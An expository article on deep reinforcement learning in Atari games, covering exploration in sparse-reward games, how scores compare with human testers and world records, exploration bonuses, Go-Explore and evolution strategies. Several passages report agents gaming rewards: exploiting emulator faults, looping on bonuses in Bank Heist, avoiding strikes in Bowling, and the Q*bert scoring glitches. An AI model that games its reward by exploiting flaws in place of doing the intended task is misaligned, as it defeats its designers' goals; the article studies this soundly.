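More experience explains only part of the difference in scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, Muesli came within 150 points of Ape-X with less than a hundredth of the experience, while the original MuZero trained on nearly as many frames as Ape-X and scored nothing. Ape-X trained on the equivalent of 12 years of continuous play, using copies that acted at random at different rates, from 40 per cent of the time to about once in 1,500 actions. Horgan, Quan and colleagues (2018) argue in *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* that this variety can be enough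 to make progress on difficult exploration problems. Ape-X's 2,500 points in Montezuma's Revenge fit that argument, but its scores in Pitfall and Private Eye do not.

MuZero's result also shows that removing reward clipping does not solve the exploration problem. MuZero compresses rewards with a formula close to a square root instead of clipping them, so a reward of 5,000 still counts for about eight times as much as a reward of 100. This preserves the difference between a treasure and a fall in Pitfall, but the agent has to reach a treasure before it can learn from that difference.

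No agent in the table averaged more than 0 in Pitfall. Even a score of 0 does not show that an agent has learned to avoid the game's hazards. When tested from positions taken from expert human games instead of the usual starting point, MuZero averaged −801, much worse than the −349 of a random player, so it had not learned a general way to avoid them.

Some rewards are also much easier to reach from these later positions, which were taken from human play. In Private Eye, a random player averages 25 points from the usual start and 663 from the later positions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the random average rises from 0 to 25. MuZero scored only 57 from the later positions in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,182 for the human tester, as it had not learned how to play those parts of the game.

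The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes Agent57 (2020) as the first deep reinforcement learning program to beat the human baseline in all 57 games of the standard set. Agent57 uses exploration bonuses, so its scores do not show what ordinary random exploration can achieve.

### Average testers and world records

Claims that agents play above human level usually rest on the human-normalized score:

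(agent's score − random player's score) / (human tester's score − random player's score)

A result of 0 per cent matches random play and 100 per cent matches the tester. In Pitfall, an agent that does nothing gets 3.4 per cent, because it avoids the 229 points that a random player loses. Researchers often report the median over all the games, which is a poor measure of the worst results because any score below the median could fall to zero without changing it. The 2021 version of MuZero with the new network has a median of 1,006 per cent, even though it scored 3.4 per cent in Pitfall and 0.1 per cent in Private Eye.

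In the original MuZero's comparison, which also included Ape-X and R2D2, MuZero had the best score in 37 of the 57 games. The human tester had the best score in only five, including Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye.

The tester's score is also much closer to the world record in some games than in others. On a scale where random play is 0 per cent and the world record is 100 per cent, the tester reaches 0.4 per cent in Montezuma's Revenge, 6 per cent in Pitfall and 68 per cent in Private Eye. An agent that beats the tester could therefore still miss more than 99 per cent of the record score in Montezuma's Revenge, but would have at least two-thirds of it in Private Eye.

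Toromanoff and colleagues compared agents with stronger human players by using records from the website Twin Galaxies, which they found for 58 of their 61 games. They trained two agents, Rainbow and a modified version called Rainbow-IQN. With no time limit on play, Rainbow-IQN beat the record in four games. In the median game, its score was 3.1 per cent of the way from a random player's score to the record.

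In Fan's figures for Kangaroo, Rainbow scores 14,638. That is nearly five times the tester's score of 3,035 on the normalized scale, but about 1 per cent of the record of 1,424,600. Toromanoff and colleagues observed that their agent easily collected rewards on the first level but never tried to reach the next one. Reward clipping may be part of the reason.

In Bank Heist, the same researchers saw an agent settle into a loop. Bonuses reappear whenever the player changes level, and the agent collected the same one repeatedly until time ran out. Each repetition earns reward, so training reinforces the loop. An agent can therefore receive steady reward without finding most of the available points.

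Agents can also fall short of records for reasons other than failing to find rewards. In Bowling, ten strikes in a row bring one large reward, which clipping reduces to 1, while knocking down a few pins at a time brings several rewards of 1. Toromanoff and colleagues found that the agent therefore learned to avoid strikes, even though they score more in the actual game. In River Raid, shooting a fuel container scores points immediately, while flying over it refuels the plane and allows longer play. The researchers attribute the agent's failure in this game to missing background knowledge, since people already know what fuel is for.

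A later paper, *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022), counts the games in which an agent matches or beats the record. Using the same measure, Fan found that at least 35 of the 57 records still stood after the best results then available. An average over games gives a very different impression. Agent57's mean was 126 per cent of the record level because a few very high scores made up for many low ones. In Assault, for example, it scored 67,213 against a record of 8,647.

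The Assault record may be weak, since few people compete for the highest score in some of these games. By contrast, the player who set the Pitfall record of 114,000 points found all the treasure, which is worth 112,000 on top of the 2,000 that every player starts with. Beating a weak record may therefore take much less skill than getting halfway to a strong one.

Time limits also affect the count, and Fan's comparison stops every game at 30 minutes. In Atlantis, GDI scored 3.8 million in that time, well short of the record of 10.6 million. When Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit, Rainbow-IQN was still playing and scoring after 100 hours, so GDI's shortfall probably comes from the time limit and not from undiscovered reward. Fan defends the limit by arguing that an agent should reach a high score quickly and that some games would otherwise continue forever with the agent going in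 circles.

*Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) reports a score of 999,999 for its agent in Asterix, one point short of the record of 1,000,000, and marks the record as unbroken. Toromanoff and colleagues discovered a fault in the emulator that subtracts a million points when the Asterix score reaches a million, so playing better would not necessarily have raised the agent's score. In Pitfall, by contrast, an agent with a score of 0 still has all 112,000 points to collect.

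### What an average score leaves out

An agent may score low because it never found the reward, because it received the reward but failed to learn from it, or because its network could not represent the behaviour needed to collect it. The score alone does not show which cause applies, and more exploration helps only with the first.

Some agents fail even when exploration is not the obstacle. In Skiing, a random player averages −17,098, while the original MuZero averaged −29,968. In Solaris, the random average is 1,236 and MuZero's was 57. Random play is enough to beat the trained MuZero's scores in both games, so MuZero must have failed to learn from good outcomes or to keep producing them. In a table of only final scores, these failures would look the same as those in Montezuma's Revenge.

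Averages can also hide occasional success. The original MuZero averaged 0.40 points over 1,000 test games of Venture, another of the sparse-reward games. That is 400 points in total, and Venture awards points in hundreds, so the agent must have scored in at most four games. It did find rewards, but a reader could easily conclude from an average so close to zero that it never had.

MuZero's zeros in Montezuma's Revenge are harder to interpret. Its score went from 0 to 2,500 after a change of network and optimizer, although neither is an exploration method. The earlier versions may have sometimes found the key but not learned from it, or the new network may have behaved differently early in training and happened to reach the key more often. The final averages are consistent with both explanations.

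Experiments with human play provide better evidence. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) compares the ordinary Ape-X with a version that also learns from recorded human games, testing both from human starting positions. The average score rose from 1,079 to 22,781 in Montezuma's Revenge and from 865 to 61,895 in Private Eye. The new version also handled large rewards and long delays differently, so the gains can't be attributed to the human games alone. But the results show that a network of this general kind can represent far better play than Ape-X found on its own. A deeper network did no better in either game, which is further evidence that network size was not the main problem.

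Pitfall may pose a problem of representation, because many of its screens look identical but lie in different parts of the jungle. An agent that sees only the last four frames can't tell such screens apart, even if one calls for going left and the other for going right. Stanley and Clune suggest this is one reason they had trouble training networks to reproduce long, high-scoring games found by their search method, Go-Explore. R2D2's memory could in principle help it keep track of where it was, but it also scored 0. Memory does little to help an agent return to a treasure it has never reached. The difficulty can be overcome, since later networks trained on Go-Explore's discoveries averaged more than 100,000 points.

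To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a record of training, including which rewards the agent received, how often, and whether its behaviour changed afterwards. The room counts for DQN in Montezuma's Revenge are one such record. DQN never entered some of the rooms, so it missed at least the rewards in those rooms because it failed to explore.

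## Experiments that supply the missing experience

If an agent misses a reward only because it never encounters it, the agent should start collecting that reward once something leads it there. Several groups have tried this in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. Some reward the agent for visiting unfamiliar places, some start it partway through a game that a person has already played, and one group runs a separate search for rewards before training begins. Scores have risen greatly, in one case past the human world record. But most of these methods change more than what the agent experiences, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the new experience.

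### Exploration bonuses

In a small game, a program can count how often the agent has tried each action in each state. If the count is N, the designers can add a bonus proportional to 1/√N to the reward, so the bonus shrinks each time the agent repeats an action in the same state. This doesn't work directly on an Atari game. Exactly the same state rarely comes up twice, so nearly every count is zero and everything looks equally new.

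Bellemare and colleagues got around this with an estimate that they called a pseudo-count. It relies on a density model, a program that assigns each screen a probability based on the screens it has processed so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen just before the agent sees it, and ρ′ the probability of the same screen after the model has learned from that one sighting. If the model simply counted, with N earlier sightings out of n screens, these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving the two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

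N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Seeing an unfamiliar screen again greatly raises the probability the model gives it, while seeing a familiar screen again barely changes it. If the probability goes from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, the pseudo-count is about 1. If it goes from 1 per cent to 1.01 per cent, the pseudo-count is about 99. The model also gives similar probabilities to similar screens, so a screen can count as familiar even if the agent has never seen that exact picture.

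The bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a new screen, 0.05 after one sighting and 0.005 after a hundred.

Bellemare and colleagues checked the estimate in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Their test program alternated between waiting and walking, each for 250,000 frames. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing, then grew roughly in proportion to the true number of crossings but stayed well below that number.

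Bellemare and colleagues then trained the same DQN-style agent with and without the bonus. After 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent without it had entered two rooms, while the agent with it regularly travelled through 15. By 100 million frames, one run with the bonus was consistently scoring 6,600. The points in those rooms had always been available, and an agent with the same learning rule collected some of them once the bonus led it further into the pyramid. They also tried starting the agent with value estimates that were too high, the remedy Williams had described, but it helped in only one of the five games they tested, Freeway.

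Across all 60 games, the bonus made less difference. The researchers added it to A3C and counted a game as a failure if the agent didn't score at least 50 per cent more than a random player. A3C failed in 15 games without the bonus and in 10 with it.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) measured novelty without a density model. Random network distillation (RND) uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, so it always converts a given screen into the same arbitrary list of numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers from the screens the agent visits. The bonus is proportional to the second network's squared error, which should be lower for places the agent has visited often (*HAC Explore*, 2021).

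The RND agent averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge and occasionally finished the first level. Burda and colleagues believed it was the first to beat the average human at the game without using demonstrations or the game's internal state. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) modifies the method by drawing the first network's outputs from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent.

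Progress in Pitfall took longer. According to *Go-Explore*, by 2019 no agent with an exploration bonus had averaged more than 0 in the game unless it was tested on a fully predictable version. Agent57, from 2020, combines a bonus for states that are new within the current episode with one for states that are new over all of training. It learns many sets of Q-values, each with its own balance between bonuses and game reward, and identifies during training which set earns the most reward. Ecoffet and colleagues report that it averaged 9,352 in Montezuma's Revenge and 18,756 in Pitfall. It needed 100 billion frames, or about 53 years of continuous play, and was tested without sticky actions, which make both games much harder.

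In *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taiga, Fedus and colleagues (2020) found that exploration bonuses tuned on one game carried over poorly to others.

Bonuses also make the experiment harder to interpret because they change the agent's reward along with its experience. The agent may then do things that earn a bonus but no points. In videos described in *Go-Explore*, agents with bonuses wander into dead ends and keep jumping needlessly because some states are reachable only in mid-air. A low score could mean that the agent never found the points or that it was pursuing bonuses instead.

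### Starting from a human recording

In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen kept the game's own reward and changed where each episode starts. They recorded about 15 minutes of play that scored 71,500, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. The agent's first training episodes began near the end of this recording. Once at least 20 per cent of its attempts did as well as the human player had from that point on, the program moved the starting point slightly earlier. It repeated this until the agent was playing from the beginning of the game.

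To learn the route to the first key, for example, the agent starts right in front of the key and only has to jump. Later it starts halfway up the ladder, then on the other side of the skull, then on the rope. At each stage it already knows how to finish from the previous starting point, so it only has to find the short stretch leading there through random variation in its actions. The agent was trained with PPO on the game score, with no incentive to copy the player's movements.

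In the "blind cliff walk", a toy problem much like the 20-choice game, an agent that works backwards through N choices has N short lessons to learn, each lasting about N steps. Its total training time therefore grows with N² instead of exponentially. For N = 20, that is roughly 400 steps instead of a million. Salimans and Chen measured both training times, and both grew as predicted.

In Montezuma's Revenge, training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors and about 50 billion frames. The finished agent scored 74,500, 3,000 more than the recording. It picked up diamonds that the human player had left behind. It also found a route that was not in the recording, using a key that reappeared after enough time had passed. The paper describes the key's reappearance as a feature of the game that Salimans and Chen hadn't known about, but the notes published with the code, OpenAI's *Learn RL policies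 on Atari by resetting from a demonstration* (2018), attribute it to a flaw in the emulator that the agent learned to exploit.

But the agent's play was fragile. With sticky actions, its average score fell from 74,500 to 10,000, and replacing 1 per cent of its actions with random ones reduced it to 8,400. Some training runs never succeeded, and OpenAI had to restart the successful one from a saved copy halfway through. Salimans and Chen also found that they needed a much larger network than usual for an Atari agent to beat such a long recording. This agent therefore differed in more than its starting points from the ones that had scored between 0 and 3,000.

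Starting an agent at later points in a game is also not enough. The DQN agent that trained from positions in human games, but without working backwards, scored only 50 in Montezuma's Revenge. Salimans and Chen found that they got no benefit from their recording unless they moved the starting point back gradually. An agent placed in an unfamiliar room with several hundred precise actions still to go has much the same problem as one at the beginning.

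The method did less well in Pitfall and in Gravitar, a sparse-reward space game. Salimans and Chen couldn't find settings that trained an agent all the way back to the start of either game, and they did not match expert scores. The recordings already contained the rewards, so a failure to discover them can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspected the agent had trouble seeing what was happening. They themselves found both games hard to play on the shrunken screen the agent receives, and larger, deeper networks did somewhat better.

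OpenAI's blog post on the experiment divides the task into finding a sequence of actions that leads to reward and learning to repeat it in slightly different situations. It concludes that finding the sequence is the harder part in Montezuma's Revenge and similar games such as Private Eye. These results don't establish which part is harder in Gravitar and Pitfall.

### Go-Explore

Go-Explore finds routes without needing a human player. Ecoffet and colleagues published it in *Go-Explore* in 2019 and an improved version in *Nature* in 2021. They began with two explanations for why agents with exploration bonuses still get stuck.

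The first problem is called detachment. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes, and the bonus for reaching new places draws it halfway through the west one. By chance, it then wanders into the east maze and keeps finding new places until it has seen all of it. The unexplored half of the west maze would still earn bonuses, but the agent has already used up the bonuses along the path there, so nothing draws it back. The network may also have lost its skill in the west maze while training on the east one.

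The second problem is derailment, in which random actions keep an agent from returning to a place that it knows how to reach. If a route requires 200 precise actions and any random action ruins the attempt, an agent that acts randomly 1 per cent of the time succeeds in about one attempt in seven, while one that does so 5 per cent of the time succeeds in about one in 28,500. Designers can lower the rate of random actions, but then the agent hardly explores after reaching its destination.

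Go-Explore avoids detachment by keeping an archive of the places it has reached. It groups similar game states into "cells", and for each cell it stores the best route found so far, the score along that route and a saved copy of the emulator. The search then repeats the same steps:

1. Pick a cell from the archive, favouring promising ones, such as those the search has rarely visited.
2. Return to it by loading the saved copy, so that no random action can spoil the journey.
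3. Take random actions for 100 decisions, repeating the previous action 95 per cent of the time.
4. Add any new cells to the archive. If the search has reached an old cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, replace the stored route.

This phase uses no neural network. It can continue without reward because it stores new cells whether or not they earn points.

The results depend heavily on how a cell is defined. In the simpler version, a cell is the screen shrunk to 11 by 8 pixels in a few shades of grey, and any two moments that look the same at that size belong to the same cell. In the version that uses domain knowledge, a cell records the player's position and room and, in Montezuma's Revenge, the level and the keys held. Hand-written code extracts this information from the screen, using the researchers' knowledge of the map.

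The search produces a list of joystick movements that works only if the game unfolds the same way each time. A second phase, robustification, trains a neural network to cope with variation. It uses Salimans and Chen's backward method, with routes from the search in place of a human recording, and adds sticky actions. The network receives only the screen, even if the search used hand-made cells. Only 40 per cent of attempts at this phase succeeded with a single route, but all five attempts with ten routes at a time succeeded.

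In the 2019 experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, the search with shrunken screens completed the first level in 57 of 100 runs. In 51 of those 57, the highest-scoring route used a bug called the "treasure room curse", which lets the player stay in the level's last room indefinitely while gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. The researchers filtered out those routes before training. The trained networks averaged 43,763 points, compared with 34,900 for human experts.

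The average score rose to 666,474 with hand-made cells. The routes used for training covered only the first three levels, but the networks completed an average of 49.7 levels because the later levels are almost the same as the third. When the researchers removed the time limit, the best run lasted 28.7 hours, completed 1,441 levels and scored 18,003,200.

Pitfall was harder at both stages. The search with shrunken screens visited 22 of the 255 rooms and found no treasure, probably because the jungle's similar-looking screens ended up in the same cells. With hand-made cells, the search reached every room, and its best routes collected 70,264 points on average. The networks failed to learn these routes at full length, but they did learn routes about half as long, which were worth 35,824 points on average. After this training, the networks averaged 59,494 points, with a best game of 107,363,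 so they had learned skills that also worked in parts of the game beyond the routes they trained on.

### The 2021 version and the world record

In the 2021 version, the program adjusts the size and shading of the shrunken screens during the search. With this change, the search found treasure in Pitfall without hand-made cells, and the trained networks averaged 6,954 points, slightly more than the average human tester. In Private Eye they averaged 95,756, and four of the five runs reliably reached the highest possible score.

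With hand-made cells, Ecoffet and colleagues got average scores of 102,571 in Pitfall and 1,731,645 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human record is about 1.2 million. To compare scores with that record, they had to fix a fault in the ALE that had not mattered before, because no earlier agent had scored high enough to trigger it. The game's score counter rolls over once it passes a million, and the software recorded the drop as a reward of −1 million. An agent trained on that signal would have had a strong incentive to stay below a million.

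The usual limit of 400,000 frames also held the scores down. Without it, one agent often passed 40 million points after the equivalent of about 58 hours of play.

The researchers also built a version that doesn't load saved emulator states. It trains a policy to travel back to a chosen cell, giving an extra reward each time the agent reaches the next cell on the stored route. After arriving, the agent explores either by acting randomly or by using the same policy to head for further cells. By the end of training, exploring with the policy had found about four times as many new cells as acting randomly.

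This agent learned to sacrifice lives, because dying loses no points in Montezuma's Revenge and can be a quick way past a hazard or back to the entrance of a room. As a result, it often reached the treasure room on its last life. Another fault in the ALE prevents a player on their last life from moving on to the next level, so a habit that helped in the first level kept the agent from all the reward in later ones. The researchers solved this by ending each episode at the first death.

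### What the agents were missing

The methods differ in how much help they give the agent beyond the game's own reward. In the table, "resets" means the program can load saved emulator states during training.

| Method | Extra help | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | Bonus | 8,152 | – |
| Agent57, tested without sticky actions | Two kinds of bonus | 9,352 | 18,756 |
| Backward training, tested without sticky actions | Human recording, resets | 74,500 | – |
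| The same agent, tested with sticky actions | Human recording, resets | 10,000 | – |
| Go-Explore, 2019 | Resets | 43,763 | No treasure found |
| Go-Explore, 2019 | Resets, hand-made cells | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| Go-Explore, 2021 | Resets | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, 2021 | Resets, hand-made cells | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore, 2021, without resets | Hand-made cells, rewards for reaching them | 97,728 | 20,093 |

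Resets are a considerable advantage because an ordinary agent has to play its way back to a distant room every time. In a 2018 blog post also titled *Go-Explore*, Alex Irpan objected that the search requires a game that either never varies or can restart from any point, and that the second phase needs restarts too. Stanley and Clune defend the approach by arguing that researchers usually train robots in simulators, which they can save and reload, and that it should be judged by whether the finished policy copes with randomness.

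That justifies Go-Explore as a method, but it doesn't settle whether ordinary agents fail because they don't discover rewards or because they can't jump back to where they left off. The version without resets is better evidence. It scored 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge, far more than any agent that used only an exploration bonus had scored, so resets can't account for the whole gain. But this version still used hand-made cells.

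Go-Explore groups similar screens into cells to guide its search. Designing the cells by hand helps because it builds in knowledge of which differences between screens matter. Ordinary agents aren't given this knowledge. In the 2021 version, hand-made cells raised the average Pitfall score from 6,954 to 102,571.

An experiment with a simulated robot arm helps separate the effect of Go-Explore's cells from the effect of its search. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, and received a reward only for succeeding. Ecoffet and colleagues found that PPO alone got no reward in a billion frames. PPO with a count-based bonus got none in two billion, even though the bonus used the same hand-made cells as Go-Explore. Go-Explore's search, which could use resets, found ways to reach every shelf within 20 million frames.

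In all 20 runs that the researchers analysed, the agents with the bonus grasped the object at least once, but in 18 of them the arm grasped it less than a tenth as often as it merely touched it. Grasping earned some of the largest bonuses available, yet the agents couldn't repeat it reliably enough to build on it. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this to derailment. An agent may therefore need to come across something many times, under conditions that let it practise, before the discovery has a lasting effect.

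Go-Explore's second phase also shows that learning a route can take more work than finding it. In the 2019 experiments with shrunken screens, the search ran for 1.2 billion frames, and training networks to follow the routes took another 4.35 billion. Some routes may be impossible to learn. *Go-Explore* gives the example of a robot crossing a busy road. Because the search saves its progress after every lucky step, it will eventually find a way straight through the traffic and keep it instead of a longer route over a bridge. No policy could cross that way reliably when the traffic changes each time.

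There is strong evidence that discovery was the main obstacle in Montezuma's Revenge. PPO, which scored 2,368 in ordinary training, learned to score tens of thousands once its episodes started close to rewards that a person or a search had already found. The larger networks and longer training probably contributed, but a larger network can't learn from rewards that the agent never receives. Private Eye seems similar, since Go-Explore reached the maximum score without hand-made cells. In Pitfall, agents needed help finding the treasure, but that help wasn't enough. Salimans and Chen's agent had a recording that led to the rewards, and the 2019 Go-Explore networks had complete routes to them, yet neither could learn to play the whole way through.

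## Scoring glitches found by evolution strategies

In 2018, the canonical evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s, found a way to score almost a million points in Q\*bert, an Atari game in which the average human tester scores 13,455. Unlike exploration bonuses and Go-Explore, the method does not deliberately push an agent towards new places. Chrabaszcz and colleagues, who ran the experiment at the University of Freiburg, attributed the score to a glitch in the game. There is only weak evidence for the widely repeated claim that human players and earlier programs had all missed the glitch.

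### How the canonical evolution strategy works

Gradient-based agents learn from the rewards that follow single actions. An evolution strategy changes the network's weights at random, plays whole games with the changed weights and uses only the final scores. Chrabaszcz and colleagues applied the canonical version to a network with about 1.7 million weights and much the same structure as DQN's. The program starts with random weights and repeats four steps:

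1. Make 798 copies of the current network and add a small random number to every weight in every copy.
2. Play one game with each copy, until it has lost all its lives or made 25,000 decisions.
3. Rank the copies by score and keep the best 50.
4. Take a weighted average of the random changes in those 50 copies, and add it to the current network.

In symbols, the update is

θ ← θ + σ Σⱼ wⱼεⱼ

where θ is the list of weights, σ sets the size of the random changes, εⱼ is the noise in the copy that finished in place j, and wⱼ is that copy's share of the average. The shares are proportional to ln(50.5) − ln(j). The best copy therefore supplies about 8 per cent of the average, the tenth about 3 per cent and the fiftieth 0.02 per cent.

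Only the order of the scores affects the weight update. A copy that ranks first with a million points has no more influence than one that ranks first with 10,000. If every copy scores zero, the ranking is arbitrary and the weights drift at random, whereas REINFORCE without a baseline would leave them unchanged.

During a game, each copy always takes the action that its network rates highest, so all exploration comes from the changes to the weights. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) suggests why this might help. A copy reacts to the same screen in the same way every time, and one change to its weights can alter its reaction to many similar screens. In a game that requires going right at 20 junctions in a row, a single lucky change could send the agent right at all of them if they look alike. This advantage disappears if the correct turns follow no pattern. The method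 also gets only one number per game, which doesn't directly show which of thousands of actions earned the points.

OpenAI had already trained Atari players with another evolution strategy in 2017. It uses the results of all the copies to estimate how the average score changes with the weights:

∇ E[F(θ)] = E[F(θ)(θ − θₜ) / σ²]

Here θₜ is the current network, θ is a randomly altered copy and F(θ) is that copy's score. OpenAI's program replaces each score with its rank. Chrabaszcz and colleagues point out that REINFORCE uses the same kind of estimate, and they call OpenAI's method equivalent to a policy gradient algorithm. The main difference is that REINFORCE varies the actions, while OpenAI's method varies the weights.

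### Two ways to score in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, and landing on a cube changes its colour. Changing every cube completes the level. A purple enemy called Coily chases the player, who normally loses a life by jumping off the pyramid.

In one solution the Freiburg team describes, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to finish the level. It waits until Coily is right beside it and jumps off the edge. Coily follows and dies, which earns the agent points, and the agent does this over and over. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent loses a life each time but scores enough to win an extra one. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-wrote, instead describes a known bug that stops the game from counting the fall as a lost life.

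Players had already documented a very similar glitch. The Atari Compendium, a website that collects tips and bugs, credits Tom E. Swingle with a version in which the player jumps off the top of the pyramid to the right. A player can use it to score more than 100,000 without leaving the first level. The site lists the agent's jump, which goes off to the left from one block lower, as a separate glitch, so the agent had found a variation on an existing trick.

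In the other solution, the agent completes the first level and then hops around apparently at random. The game doesn't move on to the second level, and the cubes blink while the score climbs rapidly to nearly a million by the time limit. The on-screen counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolls over several times. The recorded total kept rising in Q\*bert, although the training software counted such a rollover as a huge penalty in Montezuma's Revenge.

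Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks with each method and tested each network on 30 games. They recorded results after the equivalent of one hour and five hours on 800 processors. The table lists the three runs' average scores from best to worst.

| Method | After 1 hour | After 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical evolution strategy | 8,000; 6,625; 5,850 | 263,242; 16,673; 5,137 |
| OpenAI's evolution strategy, as rebuilt in Freiburg | 8,275; 1,400; 1,250 | 12,775; 5,075; 4,300 |

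Only one of the six runs scored in the hundreds of thousands. Its policy, which used the blinking glitch, scored low in 22 of its 30 test games. Its average of 263,242 means about 7.9 million points in total, so the eight successful games must have averaged a little under a million points.

The same network played all 30 games, which differed only in how long the agent had to wait at the start, up to 30 steps. That was enough to make the exploit fail most of the time, so the agent had learned a sequence that triggers the glitch under some timings and had no general method for producing it.

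### The cause of the glitch, and whether people had seen it

The Freiburg team did not know why the game failed to advance. Some players suspected the emulator, but within about a month one of them had reproduced the glitch on a real console. In *qbert infinite points* (2018), a thread that mckafka99 started on the AtariAge forum, the player gsampson35 describes copying the agent's moves, pausing for a split second when the level ends, and then moving again. According to the Atari Compendium, the glitch depends on the pause. When players repeated the agent's moves exactly, a red Coily appeared and the next level began as usual.

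Kotaku reported later in 2018 that players had also reproduced the glitch in tool-assisted speedruns, which they build frame by frame in an emulator. The article doesn't identify any of these runs. The console demonstration is better evidence because it rules out an emulator fault and shows that a person can get the timing right by hand.

The most detailed explanation comes from a 2020 post by ChildOfCv in another AtariAge thread, *ai beats qbert in all new way*. At the end of a level, the game runs a countdown timer for the bonus, which is stored in memory directly after a list of horizontal positions for the objects on the pyramid's lower rows. A separate bug sometimes makes Coily move two squares at once. If this happens near the bottom just as the level ends, he may land in a seventh row that doesn't exist. The game would then keep writing his position over the timer, so the timer would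 never reach zero and the level would never end.

ChildOfCv called this "just a theory" and had not yet checked it by inspecting the game's memory. The theory fits a post that another player, FujiSkunk, had written in mckafka99's thread two years earlier. FujiSkunk was fairly sure that the glitch happens only if Coily is on the board when the level ends.

FujiSkunk also claimed to have encountered the glitch often in ordinary play. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* (2018) reported that no human was believed to have discovered the agent's tricks. Lehman and colleagues say the bug was previously unknown, even to the game's original developers, but those developers had worked on a different version. Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade game, told the BBC that he was not familiar with the Atari port's code.

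FujiSkunk posted this recollection after the agent's video came out, so it can't prove that people found the glitch before the agent did, and another keen player in the thread had never seen it. But FujiSkunk describes usually dying before noticing any extra points. If that is accurate, at least one person had repeatedly triggered the glitch without learning that it raised the score.

### Did gradient-based agents miss it?

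Lehman and colleagues write that the exploit raised the best score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. They overlook QR-DQN, a Q-learning agent that estimates the whole range of returns an action might bring instead of just the average. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017), published four months before the Freiburg paper, reports a score of 572,510 for one version of it. *IMPALA* (2018), published in the same month as the Freiburg paper, reports 351,200 for a policy-gradient agent. Both scores are higher than the average of the best Freiburg run but lower than the scores in its eight successful games.

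Later agents also scored in the hundreds of thousands. *Agent57* (2020) gives results for Agent57 and for a version of R2D2 that adjusts its own exploration and discount settings during training. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduces MEME, an agent that learns from much less experience than Agent57.

| Agent | Published | Average score in Q\*bert |
|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN-0 | 2017 | 26,646 |
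| QR-DQN-1 | 2017 | 572,510 |
| IMPALA, shallow network | 2018 | 18,901 |
| IMPALA, deep network | 2018 | 351,200 |
| Canonical evolution strategy, best run | 2018 | 263,242 |
| MuZero | 2019 | 72,276 |
| Agent57 | 2020 | 580,328 |
| R2D2 (Bandit) | 2020 | 777,071 |
| MEME, after 1 billion frames | 2022 | 238,454 |

It is unknown whether any of the gradient-based agents used the blinking glitch. They could instead have used the Coily trick, exploited some other fault or played well for a long time.

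Some of the scores suggest an unusual source of points. The two versions of QR-DQN differ only in a detail of how they measure prediction errors, yet one scores more than 20 times as much as the other. IMPALA's score rises almost as sharply with a deeper network. MEME's average of 238,454 has a spread of 272,387, and the Freiburg run also has a large spread, 433,050. One would expect such results if an agent either finds an endless supply of points or doesn't.

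The scoring rate also supports this. Games in the Agent57 experiments lasted at most 30 minutes, so R2D2 must have averaged at least 430 points per second. The blinking glitch produced nearly 600 per second in its successful games. But the Coily trick can also go on indefinitely, and it's impossible to tell from a final score which of the two an agent used. Someone would have to watch the games or check whether the agents ever left the first level.

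QR-DQN's score of 572,510 also needs some caution because it is the best result from tests run after every million frames of training. Toromanoff and colleagues criticise this way of reporting as statistically biased. Still, one good result is enough to show that gradient-based agents can find this much reward in Q\*bert.

### Other differences in the training

Even if gradient-based agents never found the blinking glitch, the search method would be only one possible reason. The Freiburg agents also trained on the actual game score instead of clipped rewards, which clearly affected their play in other games. In Space Invaders, the best agent hit the valuable mother ship every time it appeared. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible and then waited where enemies enter the game, although it couldn't tell when the effect was about to wear off. Clipping probably matters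 less for the blinking glitch, because a steady stream of points still gives steady rewards after clipping, and QR-DQN got its high score with a training procedure modelled on DQN's.

The evolution strategy also doesn't discount future rewards, which helps with any plan that takes a long time to earn them. In the blinking glitch, the agent has to finish the level first, but it then scores points quickly.

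Chrabaszcz and colleagues let training games continue after a lost life so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives. Ending each game at the first death, as in DQN's training, could prevent an agent from learning the Coily trick, unless the game does not count the fall as a death. It may also matter for the blinking-cubes glitch. A forum user who watched the video of that glitch noted that the agent first loses three lives by jumping off the bottom of the pyramid, then completes the level on its last life. The agent lost no points for these deaths, so ranking the copies by score did not discourage them.

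Play was also very predictable. In nine of the other eleven sets of Q\*bert tests, all 30 games ended with the same score. Sticky actions would probably have made the blinking glitch much harder to learn, since even a short wait at the start usually spoiled it. But the Agent57 experiments also left out sticky actions, so their absence doesn't distinguish the Freiburg agents from all the others.

The amount of experience also differed. The first Freiburg results came from runs of up to a billion frames, five times as many as in a standard DQN run, and none of those runs averaged more than 8,275. The high scores appeared only with further training.

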